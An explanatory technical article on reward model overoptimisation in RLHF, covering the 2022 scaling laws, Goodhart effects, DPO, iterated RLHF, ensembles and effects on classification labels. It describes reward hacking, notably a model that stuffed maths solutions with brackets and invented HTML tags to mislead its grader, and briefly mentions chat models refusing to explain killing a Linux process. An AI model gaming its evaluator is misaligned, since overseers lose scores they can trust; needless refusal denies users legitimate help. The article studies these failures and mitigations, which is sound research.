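# Reward model overoptimisation in RLHF and its effects on how language models classify

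## How a reward model trains a language model, and how that model assigns labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to raise the reward model's score for its answers. OpenAI made the method widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF remains a standard part of building chat assistants, although developers now combine it with other kinds of training, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

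The reward model's score only approximates what people want. Overoptimisation is training a model, or selecting among its answers, past the point where the true quality of the answers starts to fall even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the better measure it stands in for the gold reward, and a 2022 experiment measured the difference between them. Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model does earn higher scores for its answers to new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of their quality.

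Many people use chat models as classifiers, for example to sort comments into toxic and harmless, or reviews into positive and negative. If RLHF changes how a model answers in conversation, it may also change which label the model gives, or how much probability it puts on that label.

### From comparisons to a reward

The process starts from a pre-trained model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning, corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers.

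*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for later work. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labellers. To train the reward model, they used about 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

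A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a next word. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons.

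Only the gap between two scores enters this loss, so adding 5 to the score of every response doesn't change the loss. The gap reflects how often people choose one answer over another, not how much better it is. A 60/40 split gives a gap of 0.405 whether everyone was unsure between two similar answers or two groups firmly disagreed. Labellers at OpenAI agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy.

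### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, the model that training adjusts. A frozen copy of its starting point serves as the reference model. Training aims to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term of the objective is the average reward of the policy's responses y. The second term penalises drift from the reference model π_ref. It subtracts β for each nat of KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses.

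The InstructGPT researchers added this penalty to limit overoptimisation, and set β to 0.02. At that value, the penalty is 0.014 units of reward for making a response twice as likely as it was under the reference model, and 0.14 for making it a thousand times as likely. A response that 60% of labellers prefer to its rival earns 0.405 more reward than the rival. Even a modest majority among labellers can therefore outweigh the penalty for a very large change in probability.

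*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Early RLHF systems used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes responses that scored better than expected more likely, while limiting the size of each update. PPO only approximates the best solution to the objective (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

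Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The reward is implicit and equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, up to a constant for each prompt.

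Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's parameters. Suppose a model answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, and the reward model scores A slightly higher. With n = 4, the system returns B only if all four draws are B, so it returns A 87% of the time. A larger reward gap would give the same result.

### How a language model classifies

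To classify a text, a user writes a prompt that contains the text, an instruction and a fixed set of permitted labels. Lambert describes two common ways to get the model's answer, both for multiple-choice tests.

One way to get a label from the model is to read its probabilities directly. Suppose that after the prompt the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.45 and "harmless" 0.15, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other openings such as "This". Dividing each label's probability by the total for the permitted labels, 0.60, gives 75% and 25%. These numbers stay fixed for a given model and prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences. They depend on the wording of the labels, since a single letter and a phrase of several words can receive quite different probabilities.

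The other way is to let the model write and then search its text for a label. With ordinary random sampling, the model would label the same comment "harmless" in about one run in four. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always writes its most probable next word, so its output doesn't show how close the decision was. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, such as "80% sure", but that statement is generated text too and need not match the label probability.

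Accuracy alone is a poor summary of a classifier's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and a model flags 80 of the toxic ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20% (20 of 100), its false-alarm rate is 5% (45 of 900), and its accuracy is 93.5%. A model that flags nothing would reach 90% accuracy with a miss rate of 100%.

Calibration concerns the probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. An invented set of 100 answers shows the arithmetic:

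| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. The model is overconfident in its top two groups and underconfident in the lowest. These errors do not cancel because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap.

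Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. The developer divides the model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) by a single number T, fitted on a separate set of items with known labels. With two labels, this divides the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) by T. At T = 2, label probabilities of 92% and 8% become about 77% and 23%. The more probable label remains more probable at any positive T, so temperature scaling can change the model's confidence without changing which label it chooses.

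### How a reward gap moves a label

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and it gives a simple rule for labels. Lambert derives it in full. Because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, the whole objective is a single average of r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log[ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

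The lower part of this fraction does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a probability distribution and adds only a term that the policy cannot affect. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

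Now let the two responses be the labels A and B. Taking the ratio of their probabilities removes Z(x), and normalising over the permitted labels leaves the ratio as it was. In logarithms:

log[π*(A|x)/π*(B|x)] = log[π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)] + (r(x,A) − r(x,B))/β

The log-odds between two labels move by the reward gap divided by β. For example, if the reference model gives a comment 60% for A and 40% for B, the reward gap is 0.2 in favour of A, and β = 0.1, the log-odds start at 0.405 and rise by 2. The odds go from 1.5 to about 11, and the split becomes roughly 92/8.

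In the second example, 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits them exactly scores A 0.405 higher than B. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the log-odds move from 0 to 4.05, and the policy picks A about 98% of the time. This happens even though the reward model fits the raters' split correctly and the policy solves its objective correctly. Whether the 98% counts as overconfident depends on how the correct answer is defined. A is correct if the majority vote decides, but only 60% of the time if the verdict of one randomly drawn rater does.

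These two cases and three others, all computed from the same formula, show how much depends on β and on the starting point:

| Reference model's share for A | Reward gap in favour of A | β | Policy's share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 0.405 | 1 | 60% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 60% | −0.04 | 0.1 | 50% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 60/40 split if the reference model gives both responses equal probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows, for pairs of responses, that an uneven reference model distorts this split. If the reference model gives A less than half the probability, the policy's share for A is too low, and in the extreme case the result is preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that removing the penalty puts all the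 probability on the response with the highest reward.

In the row that starts at 40%, the chosen label changes from B to A. Temperature scaling cannot change it back, because it shrinks the log-odds towards zero without changing their sign. A reward gap can therefore cause damage that recalibration does not repair.

A reward gap that is the same for every item shifts the threshold for flagging. Suppose the reward for "toxic" is always 0.2 higher than the reward for the other label, and β = 0.1. Every item's log-odds of "toxic" then rise by 2, so the policy flags any comment that the reference model gave at least a 12% chance of being toxic. This lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

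Training only approximates this solution. PPO stops after a limited number of updates. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which may shift probability towards responses that appear in neither group. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by using the formula to reweight 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt instead of training a policy.

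A larger uncertainty is whether the reward learned from chat carries over to label answers, since the formula applies to classification only to the extent that it does. Classification made up 3.5% of the prompts in the InstructGPT reward data, while open-ended generation made up 45.6%. A reward model trained on rankings of stories and explanations will still score the one-word answers "toxic" and "harmless", but those rankings give little reason to trust the difference between the two scores. The difference could be close to zero, or it could reflect some feature of chat answers, such as a cautious tone.

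The policy can also change on tasks that the reward model never scored, because all tasks share the same parameters. In the InstructGPT experiments, PPO training on customers' prompts lowered performance on several public language datasets. Mixing some of the original pre-training into the updates reduced these declines. Raising β lowered reward considerably and still did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension tests. The experiments did not establish that overoptimisation caused the declines.

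### Five possible causes of a changed label

Some early chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, in effect classifying a harmless request as harmful. Critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers this inaccurate and points instead to the developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Explaining why a model's labels changed after training requires the same care, because at least five different causes can produce the change.

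In overoptimisation proper, the proxy reward keeps rising while a better measure, such as accuracy against trusted labels, rises and then falls. Detecting this pattern requires measuring both at several checkpoints of one training run, or across runs with several values of β or n. Comparing only the models before and after training cannot reveal a peak in between.

A reward bias can arise without overoptimisation when the reward model learns a preference that the labellers actually had. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned that preference. Even light training with such a reward model would push a policy towards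 hedging. In a moderation task, the equivalent bias would be a consistently higher reward for the more cautious label.

Sharpening moves probabilities away from the middle without changing the chosen labels. It follows from the formula whenever the reward favours the label that the reference model already favoured. It does not always occur, but depends on the direction of the reward gap. In the last row of the table above, a small gap favouring the other label turns a 60/40 item into an even one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the reference model and those answers. If fitting a single temperature restores calibration and accuracy has not changed, sharpening is the likely explanation.

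Instruction tuning comes before reward-model training and can itself change a model's labels and probabilities. OpenAI's team made 16 passes over the data for the models it trained only on demonstrations. After the first pass, the models' probabilities began to fit held-out demonstrations less well, although the extra passes improved human ratings. The models that went on to reinforcement learning had only two passes, with some pre-training text mixed in. Comparing a pre-trained model with its finished chat version (the aligned model) therefore combines the effects of instruction tuning and preference training. Separating them requires the checkpoint between the two stages.

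Sampling and prompt noise can look like any of these. Lambert reports that changing the prompt format can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero, and that most post-training evaluations in one open project, Olmo 3, had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points even with the set-up held constant. A label that flips between two versions of a model may also flip between two runs of the same version, so researchers need to repeat the runs and vary the prompt wording before attributing the flip to training.

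## The 2022 experiment that measured overoptimisation

OpenAI researchers observed overoptimisation two years before anyone measured it in detail. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries from the dataset. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the reward model still predicted improvement. In the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

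Tracing such a curve finely is expensive because every point needs many new human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human labellers with a model. Much of the later work on the subject, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), uses the same design.

### A reward model in place of people

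Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They treated its score as the gold reward and used it to pick the better response in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models on these choices. Scoring a response with the gold model takes very little compute, so the researchers could track the gold reward throughout training.

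The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team kept 10% of them for testing. The response with the higher gold score always counted as the winner, however close the scores were, so the data contained none of the disagreement found among human labellers. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The team optimised its responses with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. The team then shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit of gold reward was one standard deviation.

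One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of n = 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the best response was a description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Gold rewards on single prompts rise and fall irregularly like this, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

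### Two laws and their peaks

The researchers plotted the average gold reward against the policy's distance from its starting point, d = √KL. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two simple formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in the training objective. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains diminish.

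Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The table gives the peaks for invented constants, with β = 0.2 for both methods, α = 1 for best-of-n and α = 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

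| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 | 20.1 | below 0 | 0 |

Under the first law, the gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and under the second at about 7.4 times. The second law cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues fixed this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but the new version extrapolated much worse.

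For best-of-n, nobody has to estimate the KL divergence. Let u be a response's rank among everything the model might write for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest proxy reward to 1 for the highest. Keeping the best of n makes a response of rank u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). If no two responses tie, the average logarithm of this factor over the responses kept is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n is a fairly gentle way of optimising. With the constants in the table, it would peak at about n = 1,400, but it would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to lose everything it had gained.

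The formula for KL also made it possible to test the best-of-n law on new data. The researchers chose the law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. The check on the reinforcement learning law was weaker because they had not fixed the law's form before collecting the data. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. The proxy scores were harder to model, and they found no formula that fitted them satisfactorily.

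Reinforcement learning with PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a far higher KL. A KL of 10 nats is a large amount of optimisation for best-of-n but a small amount for PPO. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy reward. PPO at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same rise in proxy reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

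### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to less overoptimisation. With the policy and the amount of data held constant, the fitted constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on β, so a small reduction in β can have a large effect. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to about 400 nats and doubles its height.

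More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Surprisingly, larger reward models did not need less data to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues had other internal results that contradicted this, and warned that it might be an artefact of the set-up.

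The larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy than the smaller one, though the experiment compared only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same.

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimisation, but varying its strength did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty raised only the proxy reward at that distance. It also made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but a run without a penalty would have had the same gold reward when it passed that point. In effect, the penalty worked like early stopping. The researchers added that this finding might be particularly sensitive to the training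 settings.

The difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. In the experiment, the gold reward shows where the peak is, but ordinary RLHF has no gold reward, and the proxy reward is of little help. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a method that holds the proxy reward near a chosen threshold. The proxy reward stayed there, but the gold reward kept changing.

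### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues used an existing classification of how this happens. The simplest type is regressional Goodhart, where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Selecting responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for high gold reward and partly for high noise.

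Write X for the gold reward, Z for the noise and x̂ for the observed proxy reward. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then

E[X | proxy = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope of a regression of the gold reward on the proxy reward. If both averages are zero and the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and a response with a proxy reward of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. The fraction is always positive when the gold reward varies at all, so noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly but can never make it fall. Since the measured gold reward did fall, something other than this noise must have caused the drop.

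One candidate is noise with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Under the starting policy, an error above one million occurs once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces one such error in every 100,000 responses raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of less than 0.0002 nats. Its responses need not be better in any other respect. If instead the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the average by 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large the errors are.

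A KL penalty therefore offers no guarantee against heavy-tailed errors. The paper also proves that, under some conditions on the two distributions, selecting ever more strictly on a proxy with such errors returns the true reward to its starting level. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

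Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed rewards. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, but the same reward model's results on random strings of tokens didn't clearly show whether the tails were heavy. The researchers also searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain overoptimisation in today's reward models. The other possible explanation is that the independence assumption is false, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that assumption.

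Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of the β term, but they did not test this. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

Dai and colleagues came closer to testing this. They used a language model to learn which next tokens the reward model's training data supports. They divided the responses that policies wrote during training into those with only supported tokens and those with at least one unsupported token. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which response was better in 75.91% of comparisons in the first group, about as often as on ordinary test data, but in 58.10% in the second, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The share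 of responses with unsupported tokens also grew during training.

Their remedy assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the other values unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point, as long as its responses stay similar to the reward model's training data. With proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the gold reward kept rising under this method, while under most alternatives, including a KL penalty, it peaked and fell. But the method cannot correct a preference that the reward model learned accurately from its data, such as one for hedging. It is also unclear what should happen when a prompt is unlike the training data, since it may have no supported response.

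In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of overoptimisation inside the reward model. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its last hidden state, a list of numbers, by a list of weights. A hidden state with a large norm (its length as a vector) can therefore produce an extreme score. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss spreads these norms too widely, and they add a penalty that keeps the rewards in each training batch summing to about zero. In their largest experiment, policies trained with the penalised reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and won 7% more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers.

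They call this dispersion the main source of overoptimisation, but they define the term more narrowly, as a reward model getting better on familiar prompts and responses while getting worse on unfamiliar ones. This is a failure to generalise that occurs before any policy has trained against the reward model. It may well contribute to the fall in gold reward, but measuring how much would require an experiment like the 2022 one with the norms controlled.

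### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

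Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, though IPO overoptimised less than the other two. When the constraint was loose, the models were usually at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 law for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula remains unsettled.

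The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest model deteriorated less. Under DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models overoptimised less in the 2022 experiment. The result therefore need not contradict the 2022 finding on policy size.

Rafailov and colleagues base their explanation on how little the comparisons constrain the policy. If a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first, the DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses keep equal odds relative to the reference model. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies this, but so does one that moves almost all its probability to the third response, which nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of what a model could write, which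 leaves a lot of room for such drift. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability onto responses absent from the data.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the trouble is that the policy leaves the territory of the reward model, an obvious answer is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies for this. Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, add up the rewards, and the result is

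R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one would add βd log k to the gold reward. With the constants in the table above, four rounds would add about 2 units at the distance where the single-round reward peaks. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. After one round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth with every method they tried.

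Two choices mattered most. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round was safest, because policies that carried on from the previous round often could not recover. In one configuration, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. This does not fit the assumption behind the formula that each round builds on the distance already covered. The benefit seems to come from a better reward model, which does not help a policy that has already overoptimised.

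Retraining a reward model is expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper version, which feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model and updates only the reward model's last layers at each training step. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points. However, the updates use no new human judgements. They compare the responses that the reward model already scores highest and lowest, so errors it makes with high confidence could survive.

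### Flatter optima, and forecasts of an edit

Another line of work changes how the policy is trained and leaves the reward model as it is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that exploits tend to be sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy between two nearly identical ones must be an error. The method therefore penalises the size of the gradient during training, which steers the policy towards broad, flat maxima.

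Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of everyday instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. A model of 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 26.3% of the time before reinforcement learning. Its win rate was 44.2% after training without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. All the runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty improved on early stopping alone, unlike in 2022. This suggests the earlier warning about sensitivity to settings was justified. The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete, and they point out that the method could even favour an error if the error formed a broad plateau.

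Developers who find a fault in a reward model usually edit it and then wait for a full training run to learn whether the edit helped. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can learn part of the answer before training. They sample about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. If responses with more headings gain more reward from the edit than other responses to the same prompt, training will produce more headings. The expected change in a feature, such as the number of headings, is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the change in reward.

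In 54 training runs with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting points. It explained 82% of the variation in how far headings, lists and length moved. Its predictions of overoptimisation held up less well. Over the first 30 steps, it ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so a team relying on a short trial run would have picked the wrong edits. The effects of replacing the reward model with a better-trained one were more predictable, and those rankings held to the end.

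Under the formula for labels given earlier, a reward gap shifts the log-odds by the gap divided by the weight of the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues found that policies settled well short of this shift. Their runs behaved as if the weight were 0.0065 higher, so at a nominal weight of 0.005 the shift would be less than half of what the formula gives. The extra term was smaller in a second experiment and vanished when the edit lowered the reward for a feature, so adding a fixed constant to the weight would not correct the formula in general.

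### What the gold model leaves out

The gold standard in the 2022 experiment was itself a reward model, and it had faults. In the riddle about holes and water, it scored the sentence about potholes slightly above "A sponge". A policy that exploited such a fault would have looked like a success. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They also note that one reward model may resemble another more than it resembles a person. Most later experiments share the problem because they also use a model as the judge. The 2020 summarisation study used human judges and also found that quality rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

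None of these experiments measured performance on a classification task. The gold reward in the 2022 experiment was an average over many kinds of instruction, so it could fall because answers became long-winded, even if all the model's labels stayed correct. It could also stay level while the model became worse at recognising toxic comments.

A mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues comes closest to a test against known answers. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on school-level problems, using as the reward a 1 to 5 grade from a second language model that was given the correct answer. Without regularisation, accuracy on new problems fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty to 67.8%. A smaller model trained the same way learned to fill its solutions with brackets and invented HTML tags that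 misled the grader. Optimising a flawed score can therefore ruin accuracy on questions with definite answers. But this trick requires free-form text, so a classifier that may answer only "toxic" or "harmless" could not use it, and any damage to its labels would have to have another cause.

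## Several reward models instead of one

A policy under heavy optimisation exploits the errors of the particular reward model that scores it. A second reward model, trained on the same comparisons from a different random start, may make different errors. If their scores for a response differ sharply, at least one is wrong, and training can discount that response. In a reward model ensemble, several reward models score every response throughout training, and a fixed rule combines their scores into one reward.

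### Why reward models disagree on unfamiliar responses

Human comparisons determine a reward model's scores only for responses similar to the ones people compared. Suppose that in every comparison the preferred answer was both longer and more detailed. One reward model may learn to reward length and another to reward detail, and both will fit the data perfectly. Their scores conflict only when an answer has one feature without the other, such as a long answer with little detail. A policy trained against the model that rewards length will produce more and more such answers.

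Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the size of such disagreements. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size.

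The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they picked the summary that people preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pre-training seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these choices may have been near-ties. Stronger evidence that the models differ comes from RLHF runs, where their rankings of the policy's responses agreed less and less as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

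### Three ways to combine the scores

For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k, the three common rules are:

Mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

Worst case: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

Variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. The table applies the rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5. The last row shows what happens to B if the third model overrates it too.

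| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 3.8, 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| B, overrated by all three | 4.0, 3.8, 3.9 | 3.90 | 3.8 | 3.90 |

B ranks first by mean score, because its two high scores outweigh the low one. A ranks first under the worst-case rule and the variance penalty. When all three models overrate B, it ranks first under every rule, and its scores vary as little as A's.

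In this example, the variance penalty also picks B when λ is below about 0.3. The worst-case rule can be too cautious, because it rejects a good answer if the third model is the one that is wrong.

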